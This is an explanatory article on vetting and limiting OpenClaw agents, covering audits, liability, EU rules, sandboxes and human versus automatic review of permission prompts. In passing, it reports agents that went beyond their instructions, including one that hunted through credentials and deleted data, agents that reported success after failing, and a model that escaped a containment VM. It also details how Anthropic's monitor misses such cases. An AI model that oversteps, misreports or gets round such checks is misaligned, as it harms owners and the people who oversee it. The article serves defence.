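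Isolation can fail too. *From the maintainers*, a page by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a test in which the firm's engineers asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine used to contain agents. The model succeeded three times, the last time by finding and combining three previously unknown flaws. It is built for security work and was told to escape, so an invoicing skill is unlikely to do the same. Still, the test is a good reason to keep real passwords off the trial machine.

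### The Trail of Bits audit of OpenClaw

In an audit, outside specialists try to break the software and report how they did it. Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw through Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI to find and fix bugs in open-source projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes pairing the firm's engineers with project maintainers and AI models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. The engineers check the models' findings by hand. OpenAI writes that this check is important because the models "produce a high volume of false positives".

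OpenClaw announced the audit results in September. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the announcement, the audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low, and none was critical. The project fixed everything it could act on in release 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term support version.

Several kinds of mistake recurred:

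- **Permissions that got lost along the way.** When an agent carried out a request in several steps, a limit that applied at the start did not always reach the later steps.
- **Several names for one thing.** If a program knows the same account under two internal names, a rule attached to one name may not apply to the other.
- **A gap between the check and the action.** The program checked one resource or action and then used a different one.
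- **Access that outlived its withdrawal.** A long-running task could continue with permissions that the owner had since taken away.

A scan of the teacher's invoicing skill would find none of these flaws, because they are in the harness. She would also struggle to find them in a trial, since the agent could work perfectly until she tried to withdraw a permission halfway through a task. The main advantage of an audit over these cheaper checks is that it can find such flaws. But even with all 24 fixed, a model may obey a planted instruction.

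The audit was partly independent, as Trail of Bits is a separate company with its own reputation to protect. However, OpenAI was a partner in the programme, employs OpenClaw's creator and supports the foundation with money and technical help, as SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* also notes. The published list of 24 flaws suggests the audit wasn't a whitewash, but the sponsor and the project may have influenced what the auditors examined, and the project itself announced the results.

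Few developers get this kind of attention. Maintainers apply to the programme, and those selected receive patches and a full week of an engineer's time. Trail of Bits invites applications from people who maintain "something the world depends on", which rules out most developers of invoicing skills. Finding bugs has also proved easier than fixing them. In the programme's running total, projects had accepted patches for 472 of the 2,055 issues found in 72 codebases, or 23 per cent.

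An audit can also miss a lot. One maintainer quoted on the same page says the programme found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, although the project had been audited the year before. The page is promotional, but the quotation is a useful warning against treating a past audit as proof that no vulnerabilities remain.

### Why counts of flaws mislead

Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* cites an earlier audit, from late January 2026, that identified 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot. The drop from 512 to 24 doesn't measure how much safer the software became, because the two audits examined different versions. They may also have differed in what they counted as a vulnerability and how carefully they confirmed each one.

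The reports sent to the project show how much confirmation matters. Steinberger writes on the OpenClaw blog that 109 of the 1,309 reports mentioned earlier claimed critical severity. The maintainers published 14 of these and rejected the other 95, or 87 per cent. They rejected 57 per cent of all reports.

He thinks researchers exaggerate because finding a flaw in a famous project is good for their careers. That is plausible, but the maintainers decided which reports were valid using their own description of intended behaviour. Someone who thinks OpenClaw should protect its users from more than it does would count some of the rejected reports as valid. Even by the maintainers' count, the project had 14 critical flaws in less than four months.

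The teacher therefore learns more from how the project handles reports than from how many there are. She can check whether it discloses its flaws, how quickly it fixes them and whether her version includes the fixes. OpenClaw has a page where she can find its advisories, but the author of a small skill probably has nothing comparable.

### Certificates and later changes

Some industries turn audits into formal certificates. The most established scheme for security products is Common Criteria, an international standard used for smartcards, network equipment and other products. According to *Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* (2026), an accredited laboratory tests the product against defined security requirements, a national body reviews the laboratory's work, and more than 30 countries recognise the certificate.

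Mariia Bakhtina, who studies certification at Masaryk University, explains in Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026) that a security certificate covers only a fixed configuration and the claims the vendor chose to make. Her team found a certified network camera that had been evaluated on the assumption that its network connection was trustworthy, so probably nobody had tested that connection. In her team's data, products certified at higher assurance levels, which require a more thorough examination, had less severe vulnerabilities but not noticeably fewer.

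Her team matched publicly known vulnerabilities to certified products. Excluding smartcards, about six in ten became public after the product was certified. Roughly 89 per cent of the matches were correct, and a late disclosure doesn't prove that the evaluators were careless, but a buyer who read only the certificate would not have known about most of these problems. Some were serious. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), from the same university, mention in *sec-certs* flaws in products with high assurance levels that let attackers recover private keys, the secrets on which encryption depends.

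A Common Criteria certificate usually lasts five years, but OpenClaw changes far too quickly for that schedule. At its pace before version 2.0, it would have more than 800 releases in five years.

So the checks need repeating, though not all of them every time. A useful aid is a fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. ClawSecure says that it watches the fingerprints of more than 2,890 skills and had recorded 661 changes by March. It also says that some previously safe skills had acquired suspicious behaviour, but not how many. A changed fingerprint doesn't show whether the change to the file was good or bad, because legitimate updates change the fingerprint too.

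Installing updates promptly does not always make customers safer, and it can expose them to attack. Help Net Security's *Week in review* reports that in autumn 2026 somebody took over the update system of cPGuard, a security product for web servers, and sent a malicious update to nearly 3,000 of them. The same roundup describes a fix for Zyxel network switches that repaired a different flaw from the one attackers were using, so the switches remained vulnerable to that attack. Staying on an old version does not solve the problem, for the reasons given earlier.

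A slower release channel helps with part of this problem. OpenClaw put the audit's fixes into its long-term version as well as its newest one, so an owner can get repairs without taking every new feature. The teacher could stay on the long-term version, turn off automatic updates for skills, and keep her dummy account with its invented pupils. When a skill has a new version, she would compare its permissions with her old list, read what changed in the instructions, and send the three test invoices again. That might take half an hour a month for one skill, or 15 hours a month for 30.

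The security company CertiK compares running an agent of this kind to managing an employee with privileged access. It advises people without technical knowledge to wait for more mature versions before giving an agent broad access to their accounts.

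## Checking the developer, and who answers for harm

A scan or an audit covers only the current files, and whoever can publish updates can change them later. Suppose the piano teacher finds two invoicing skills with identical contents, one from an accounting firm in her town and one from an account opened last week. The two skills are equally safe today, but their publishers are not equally likely to keep them safe.

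The firm has a record, so she can find out how it treated earlier customers. If she pays for the skill, their contract probably requires the firm to fix it if it breaks. The firm would lose business if people learned that it had copied parents' addresses, whereas the owner of a week-old account can abandon it and open another. She also knows where to send a claim if the skill causes her to lose money.

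These advantages have limits. A developer's record is most useful when the earlier work was similar. Steinberger's years at his earlier company, for example, revealed little about whether he could make an agent secure enough for strangers to use. A legal claim is worth bringing only if the defendant can pay and is within a court's jurisdiction. Someone who takes over a developer's account can also take over the reputation attached to it.

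### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified account | Somebody controlled an email address, phone number or web domain when the platform checked | Whether that person is honest, or still controls the account |
| Signed release | The holder of a particular key approved this exact file | Whether the file is safe |
| Build record | Which source code went into the finished program | Whether anyone has read that code |
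| Ownership history | Who could publish updates, and since when | What the present owner intends |
| Disclosure policy | How to report a flaw, and what the developer counts as one | Whether the developer fixes it |
| Published test results | How one version did in the tests the developer reported | How it will do with the user's own accounts and skills |

Signatures are the easiest of these to misread. To sign a release, the developer's software calculates the file's fingerprint and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. The user's computer recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a single character or signed with a different key, so it catches tampering between developer and user. But a criminal can sign malware with their own key, and the check will succeed. The check also helps only if somebody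 runs it, and Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw installed skills without a signature check.

A user may read harmless source code on GitHub and then install a program that somebody built from different code. To address this, the service that built the program can issue a signed build record stating which version of the source it used. The record doesn't cover anything the program downloads later, such as the changing packages that Corelight found beneath its connector.

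Ownership history matters because attackers take over established skills. For OpenClaw, it is useful to know who can publish a release. Steinberger writes on the OpenClaw blog that he used to publish releases alone. He and another foundation employee now handle them through a scripted process that ends with a sign-off.

He also describes the project's written security policy, which sets out whom the software trusts and which behaviour is intended. Maintainers can cite the policy when they reject a security report, so a user should read it before feeling reassured by it. The lack of a cash reward for reports is not necessarily a bad sign. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their reward in January after a flood of reports that sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could use.

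### How many developers publish safety tests

Test results are the most direct evidence about an agent, but few developers publish them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Each could carry out general tasks with limited oversight, and each either attracted wide public interest or came from a prominent or highly valued developer. The list includes ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code but not OpenClaw, which was then about five weeks old.

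| What the researchers found in public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A reward or other programme for reporting flaws | 18 |
| A general safety framework | 15 |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 |
| A safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no results from the developer's internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. The AI Agent Index website adds that 13 of the agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and that developers had disclosed any safety evaluation for only four of those 13.

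Developers may have run tests that they did not publish. The researchers used public documents and did not test the agents themselves. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies made substantive comments. The sample favours large developers, so it can't show what small ones publish, though they are unlikely to publish more.

A general safety framework is a poor substitute for test results. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says such frameworks "sound reassuring" but come with limited evidence. HubSpot, which sells business software, names a firm that tried to break into its Breeze agents but publishes neither the method nor the results, so a buyer learns only that a test took place.

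A safety report on the underlying model isn't enough either. Most of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose makers publish such reports, but Staufer and colleagues warn that these can give false assurance because an agent's risks also depend on its tools and autonomy. Even full publication doesn't mean that a product is safe. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, but it was also one of eight agents with known security incidents or concerns. Its openness may partly explain why people know about its problems.

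### Code that anyone can read

A little-known developer can't offer a famous name or a laboratory's testing budget. Steinberger argues that public code and public fixes can make up for this, and he ends his post on the OpenClaw blog by claiming that "open is how we get to safe at all."

The Index supports his argument more strongly than he does. Of its 30 agents, 23 are entirely closed, so their users depend on what the company chooses to publish. OpenClaw's code is open, so an outsider who suspects a flaw can find the code responsible, test the fix and see how long it took. In this way, an unknown developer can build a record that users can check. If the developer disappears, the licence lets others continue the work.

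OpenClaw has also received help because it is open. By Steinberger's account, Nvidia contributed engineering time, and Tencent added full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub. Automated tools check code for weaknesses before the project accepts it, and tests of complete agent tasks run on every proposed change. The maintainers have moved functions out of the core program into plug-ins, so there is less code that every user must trust.

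But public code may never have been reviewed by anyone outside the project. OpenClaw changes faster than any one reviewer could follow, and Steinberger writes that most of his maintainers have day jobs. The flaws that Trail of Bits confirmed were in public code too.

OpenClaw also attracts far more attention than most open projects. Steinberger calls it the most-watched AI agent project in the world, and companies that depend on it have a reason to pay for repairs. The author of an invoicing skill has no such help, and most skills on ClawHub have no visible feedback. For a small skill, the main benefit of openness is that the teacher may be able to read all of it herself.

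### Who pays for a wrong invoice

Suppose the teacher's agent misreads her calendar, bills 40 families for lessons they had cancelled, and copies every invoice to all of them. The parents will complain to her, and she will have to refund them. She may also have to answer for disclosing their personal details. Whether she can recover any of her losses depends on who else contributed to the harm and whether she can make them pay.

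Each party can plausibly blame another. She chose the accounts, the permissions and the wording of the request. OpenClaw's developers wrote the harness and its default settings, but they give it away under the MIT licence, which provides it "as is" and disclaims liability. The skill's author wrote the invoicing instructions, but may be anonymous or live abroad. The model's provider did not choose the skill or the accounts, and ClawHub listed the skill but did not write it.

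Staufer and colleagues describe the same problem in business products. A company that sets up an agent on HubSpot's platform can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't foresee every use of the agent. They argue that this leaves nobody clearly responsible.

No court appears to have decided how to divide such a loss among the owner, the harness developer, the skill's author, the model provider and the registry. A disclaimer may not settle the matter, because many countries limit how far a business can disclaim liability to consumers, but it is unclear how those limits apply to a free agent. Current lawsuits mostly concern issues other than who compensates an agent's owner. Amazon's case against Perplexity, for example, challenges the Comet browser's activity on Amazon's site without identifying itself as an agent.

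For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. It covers the destruction of private data but not of data used for work, so it would not cover a loss like the one at PocketOS. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

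### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU also regulates the security of digital products directly, whether or not a customer sues. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe security incidents. They must send:

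1. an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem;
2. a full notification within 72 hours;
3. a final report, due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for an incident.

Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will generally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the Commission's guidance by the law firm Orrick. They can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, by the law firm BCLP.

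ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, defines an exploited flaw in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as one that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. The duty to report exploited flaws therefore would not cover a flaw that an auditor finds first. It is less clear how the Act treats a model that obeys a planted instruction, or one that deletes the wrong emails when nobody is attacking it. The Commission has said that later guidance may explain how the Act fits with the EU's separate AI Act.

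Open-source software gets special treatment, which depends on who supplies it and how they make money. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 is not binding, but on Orrick's reading it would sort the people around an agent roughly as follows:

- A hobbyist who gives a skill away, without making money from it in other ways, is outside the Act.
- Someone who charges for the skill is a manufacturer. So, potentially, is someone whose free skill requires users' personal data for purposes beyond security or compatibility.
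- A contributor who sends in code but does not control releases is not responsible for the product.
- A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw is the manufacturer of that product and must take due care over the parts it includes.

The OpenClaw Foundation probably counts as an open-source software steward, an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. OpenAI's donations would not by themselves make the foundation a manufacturer, because the recitals of the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), state that financial support from manufacturers does not alone make a project commercial.

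Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws, but the European Commission confirms that they face no administrative fines. Their duties also appear to start later. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA* gives the date as 11 December 2027, and ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says stewards will use the reporting system "once applicable". If so, a company selling a product based on OpenClaw may already have to report an attack within 24 hours, while the foundation that maintains OpenClaw's code does not yet have to.

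The Act may not apply to a commercial agent either. It covers software that users install, but usually not software that runs only on a company's servers. An agent that people use through a web page may therefore not be covered, though it could be if the service supports an app that they install.

### NIST's work on agent identity

Before anyone can assign blame, they need to know who or what acted. In the gardening club example, the calendar service's records could not show whether the member or her agent had added the lemon cake.

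The US standards institute, NIST, is studying this problem through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper the center published on 5 February 2026, concerns agents in organisations rather than homes. The NCCoE asks what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the identity should last or expire with the task, and how to issue, update and revoke the agent's keys.

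The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned demonstration project. No standard is finished yet, and the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still invites comments.

ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the Index to sign its requests to websites, which lets a site verify where they came from. Six of the agents identified themselves in ways that resembled an ordinary Chrome browser. A signed request could help the teacher show that her agent, rather than she, sent the invoices, but it would not show whose instruction led the agent to send them or whether she had authorised it.

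### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

An institution can avoid many of these questions by barring its staff from using an agent. In March 2026, Chinese authorities moved to restrict government agencies, state-owned companies and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers. They cited security concerns, including data leaks and unauthorised deletion, as well as heavy energy use.

Local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around OpenClaw, and Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. But the authorities were stricter about workplaces where a mistake could expose other people's money or records.

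An institution has good reason to make this decision centrally. A bank clerk who connects an agent to a work mailbox saves herself time, but most of the risk falls on customers, who had no say. She also can't be expected to audit a harness or trace a skill's author. The bank can do both, and it has to answer to the customers if something goes wrong. A ban spares the bank from judging each model, skill and set of permissions.

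But the bank also gives up harmless uses, such as a reminder service with no access to customer data. Some staff may use private devices instead, where the bank can see even less.

European institutions can make similar choices. The European Union's Act lets any public or private body set stricter security requirements for the products it buys or uses than the law requires for their sale. A school could therefore ban OpenClaw from its staff computers even if the software met every legal requirement. The piano teacher works for herself, so she has to make that decision herself.

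## Limiting and supervising an agent while it runs

The piano teacher may never know whether she can trust her agent's software, but she can limit the damage it can do. Her expected loss is roughly the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the resulting damage. Vetting lowers the chance, and limits on the agent's access, money and time lower the damage. These limits work in much the same way whether the problem is a malicious skill, a planted instruction or an accidental misreading.

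O'Reilly, the penetration tester who found the exposed control panels, became OpenClaw's security adviser. In an interview reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, he said he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unfettered access to his business.

Suppose the teacher's agent answers parents' emails about rescheduling lessons, keeps the lesson calendar up to date, and sends the monthly invoices.

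### Separate accounts and narrow credentials

The quickest way to set this up would be to connect her own mailbox, which also contains private letters, bank notices and password-reset messages for her other accounts. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, treats OpenClaw as a case of privileged access, the security term for account access powerful enough to need special control. An agent connected to her whole mailbox would have that kind of access.

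She could instead open a second mailbox for lessons, ask parents to write there, and give the agent access to only that mailbox and the lesson calendar. If the agent then deleted everything it could reach, she would lose some emails about lessons and a calendar she could rebuild.

Credentials can narrow the agent's access further. Some services let an owner grant permission to read a calendar but not change it, or to write draft emails but not send them. The teacher should check what each permission includes, because PocketOS had not realised that its token allowed deletions. She can also test the permissions by asking the agent, on her dummy account, to do something they should prevent.

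A credential should also be easy to cancel. If the agent has its own token, the teacher can cancel it on the mail provider's website without changing her password. Some credentials expire by themselves. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes temporary cloud machines, used for coding, whose credentials last ten minutes, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. An agent that checks mail all night needs longer-lasting access, which the teacher would have to remember to cancel.

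The harness can also keep credentials away from the model. The release notes for OpenClaw 2.0 (*v2026.8.1*) describe a new store for secrets, from which OpenClaw can insert a "protected" credential into a request to an approved destination without showing it to the model. But OpenClaw does not encrypt the store on disk, so anyone who can open the store's files on the teacher's computer can read the credentials.

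### Sandboxes and lists of allowed destinations

By default, OpenClaw's sandbox has no network connection or administrator rights and cannot change system files. If the invoicing skill contained a hidden script, the script could not read the teacher's tax returns or contact its author's server.

The skill might also stop working, because a mail program cannot reach the mail provider without network access. Once the teacher opens a connection for it, the sandbox still protects her computer but no longer the mailbox.

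Nvidia's NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw inside a protective runtime, offers a compromise. According to Nvidia's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), the agent may contact only the services on a list, and the runtime asks the operator before allowing any other. The starting list includes GitHub, Telegram and the npm registry, which suits a programmer. The teacher would have to write her own list, because her agent needs access to her mail provider, not npm.

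Auth0, a company that sells login software, recommends similar lists of allowed commands, folders and connected apps, with everything else forbidden. It also advises owners to require confirmation before the agent deletes files, installs software or accesses credentials. Such lists are easy to maintain for an agent with three jobs, but an owner who asks for something new every day would have to keep extending them and might end up allowing almost everything.

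Organisations can build more protection than this. The United Nations University runs OpenClaw in hardened containers, behind a sign-in system its own team wrote, which few individuals could do.

### Caps, delays, logs and a way to stop

A spending cap works best when the service that takes the money enforces it. An instruction to spend no more than £20 can drop out of the agent's text, as Yue's instruction did, but a prepaid balance with the model provider runs out even if the agent has lost the instruction. The teacher's agent does not need a payment card. She could also cap outgoing mail at 60 messages a day, enough for 40 invoices and the usual replies. This would limit the damage if the agent started answering the same emails repeatedly, as one did in *Agents of Chaos*.

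A delay gives the teacher time to notice a mistake. Outgoing mail could wait an hour, and deleted mail could stay in the trash for 30 days, as long as the agent has no permission to skip the wait or empty the trash. A delay enforced by the hosting company could have made a large difference at PocketOS. A delay helps only if somebody looks during it, so the teacher would also need a notification on her phone.

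Logs let her find out what happened. OpenClaw 2.0 can record approvals, the agent's tool use and the delivery of outgoing messages. The agent's own summary is no substitute, since several agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported success when they had failed. She can also check the logs against the mail provider's sent folder, as long as the agent can't delete messages from it.

She also needs a way to stop the agent from her phone, which Yue lacked. A test release from February, *openclaw 2026.2.24-beta.1*, added more phrases that stop the agent, including versions in other languages and with exclamation marks. The release notes don't mention Yue's case. A phrase works only when it is the whole message, so "please stop and tell me what you've deleted" would presumably reach the model as ordinary text.

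A more reliable method is to cancel the agent's token with the mail provider, which can then refuse its requests even if OpenClaw is still running. If the teacher instead revokes a scheduled task's standing approval inside OpenClaw, the change applies from the next run, so it does not work as an emergency stop.

The table sets out what each limit would do for her.

| Limit | Harm it prevents or reduces | What she gives up |
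|---|---|---|
| Separate mailbox and calendar | Loss or theft of her private mail | Help with anything in her own inbox |
| Permission to draft but not send | Emails going out without her | Replies while she is teaching or asleep |
| Sandbox | A skill reading or damaging her other files | Tasks that need those files, or a network she has not opened |
| Caps on money and messages | Runaway bills and repeated emails | Some replies in an unusually busy week |
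| One-hour delay on sending | Mistakes that she notices within the hour | Quick answers on the day of a lesson |
| Trash the agent can't empty | Permanent loss of mail | Some storage space |
| Log she checks weekly | Errors that continue for months | A little time, and some privacy |
| Stop control on her phone | Further damage once she has noticed | Almost nothing |

The separate mailbox is probably the most worthwhile limit, because it removes the largest possible loss and the agent can still do all three jobs. Permission to draft but not send protects best against embarrassing emails, but it is also the least convenient. It is the only limit that would reliably stop the agent from billing the right parent for a lesson that never took place, because somebody has to read the invoice before it goes out to catch that error.

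### What OpenClaw 2.0 leaves off by default

An owner who installs OpenClaw 2.0 and changes nothing gets few of these limits. In particular:

- **The sandbox is still off**, as TechSpot confirmed, and so are approval prompts for an agent with a single trusted owner.
- **Older sessions keep their earlier permissions.** Version 2.0 lets an owner set a session to read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, but it doesn't apply these modes to existing sessions automatically.
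- **Incognito conversations are off**, and they protect less than the name suggests. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) explains that the model provider still receives every message and that tools can still write files.

Other protections are on from the start. The gateway accepts connections only from the owner's computer, and setup stops rather than open OpenClaw to a network without a login. These two protections address the exposed control panels of early 2026. If an owner has turned approvals on but OpenClaw has nowhere to show the approval prompt, it refuses the command by default.

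The maintainers deliberately chose loose settings, which is reasonable for programmers who understand the risk and want the agent to get on with its work, but harder to defend for newcomers. According to Rudolph, version 2.0 moved configuration out of the initial setup, so new owners may start using the agent before they see these settings.

An owner can run `openclaw sandbox explain` to see where the agent's commands will run, and `openclaw security audit` to list settings that differ from the recommended ones.

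The main changes since then have been in other areas. The main features of OpenClaw's October release, *v2026.10.1*, are ways to find installed skills, support for small apps inside the chat, and full backups. The foundation has also introduced OpenClaw Enterprise, a free platform that began at OpenAI and is meant for organisations. According to IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise*, the platform separates trusted from untrusted work and combines sandboxing with finer permissions and checks by a language model. The foundation considers it ready for internal pilots, but it has not reached version 1.0, and it needs server software that an IT department would run.

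### How well people review permission prompts

If the teacher turns on approval prompts, OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command she saw, and it can prompt her again if a scheduled task changes. This protects her only if she reads the prompts.

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on whether people review permission prompts carefully, using its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 per cent of the commands were safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. A test of what reviewers miss has to include commands that they ought to reject.

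Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The researchers gave the same commands to "auto mode", a check that uses a language model to decide whether an action may go ahead.

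The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the automatic check blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic's published totals also show how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human review would therefore have added little to the automatic check. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. Another 110 got past both.

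The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. Growing fatigue is the more obvious explanation, and AI Now expects it in people working under time pressure, but those still working after 50 prompts may have been quicker or less cautious from the start.

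### How far to trust Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most paid plans. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. The choice of commands also affects the results, because a check designed to stop certain kinds of action will do well on a test made up of those kinds.

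Still, these problems are unlikely to account for the whole gap. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. In May and June, the company used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the difference could partly reflect what the safety systems flag in each mode. People also choose their mode, and those who approve by hand may be doing riskier work.

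Two outside companies tested the automatic check, though neither compared it with human reviewers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12 per cent of these attacks at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attacks succeeded. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode, so the result is mostly due to the models rather than auto mode. The same test gives better evidence for automatic checks in OpenAI's agent, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. With full access, 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83 per cent when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

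All these results are about coding. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and small teams, but the figures apply only to Claude Code. The teacher may be better at reviewing her agent's work than the testers were at reviewing commands, because she knows which pupils came to their lessons, but she may get tired just as quickly.

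### Why people question plans more than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before starting. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action.

Anthropic reports this difference but did not test what causes it. Several explanations are likely. Users see a plan once, at the start, when they still have their goal in mind and can easily change course. The plan is usually in plain language, so they can compare it with what they asked for. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way, often over a technical step whose purpose is hard to see. After approving dozens of harmless prompts, users also approve the next one out of habit.

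The gap between the two rates suggests that people pay more attention when they have a real choice to make. But the rates don't measure how well people detect danger. Someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

For the teacher, this means reviewing a few important decisions instead of every step. At the end of the month, her agent could prepare one table with each family's name, address, lessons and total, and send nothing until she approves it. She would probably spot a bill for a cancelled lesson in the table, but might approve it without noticing if it came up late in a series of 40 prompts. The agent could do routine work, such as reading the calendar, without her approval.

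A plan can't cover everything that happens after she approves it. An agent may run into something unexpected and improvise, as the PocketOS agent did when a credential failed. So she would still want the limits on access and a separate prompt before any action she couldn't undo.

### Does an automatic check only move the trust?

Someone who doubts that a language model can be trusted with a mailbox may not be reassured by a second language model monitoring the first, since the second could make the same mistakes. In Claude Code, the same company also makes both models, so the user has no independent check.

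Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* offers a partial answer. The check it describes reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so instructions planted there don't reach it directly. It doesn't read the agent's explanations either, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic gave the check this extra material, it did worse at catching agents that had exceeded their instructions.

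The check also has a narrower task than the agent, because it only has to determine whether the user authorised an action, not how to finish the job. Its rules cover several of the failures described earlier. One forbids searching through stored credentials for a key that works, which is what the PocketOS agent did. Under another, a vague request to "clean up" does not authorise a mass deletion. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns control to a person.

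Even so, when Anthropic tried the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it allowed 17 per cent of them. The sample is small, but these cases are closer to ordinary accidents than invented attacks are. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The agent and its check can therefore misread a loose instruction in the same way.

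Anthropic's check has two stages. The first is quick, but it blocks 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of the 52 real cases. The second is slower and rechecks whatever the first blocked, which cuts the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raises the misses to 17 per cent. Anthropic could make the check stricter by using only the first stage, but it chose the two-stage version, which interrupts people less.

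Anthropic mainly defends the check by comparing it with what people actually do. It is clearly an improvement for someone who has turned prompts off. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

That is a fair argument for adding the check to other limits, but a weak reason to remove them. A mailbox the agent can't reach stays safe even if the agent and the check both misunderstand the teacher. She can let the check handle the many small decisions she would otherwise approve without much thought, and personally decide on the monthly invoices and anything she couldn't undo.

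## How users weigh convenience against oversight

An agent that has to wait for approval can do nothing while its owner is asleep, teaching or on a plane. For many jobs, the wait removes most of the benefit, so even owners who understand the risks may let an agent act alone.

### The case for leaving an agent alone

Omar Shahine, a vice-president at Microsoft, built a household assistant called Lobster on OpenClaw in his spare time. By Microsoft's account, it handles travel logistics and sends his family reminders. He gave it its own email address and split the work among three agents with different access. Within eight weeks there were nine agents. GeekWire (2026) reports that he wants agents to act when their owners can't, for example by ordering food during back-to-back meetings or moving a call that clashes with a family dinner.

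These tasks are easy, but having to remember them and stop doing something else is a burden. An agent that asks before each step leaves much of that burden in place. Twenty prompts a day, at a minute each, would take more than two hours a week.

Companies make a similar case for having agents work overnight. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents at night, and its engineers review the finished code in the morning. The engineers still check the work, but only once, when it suits them.

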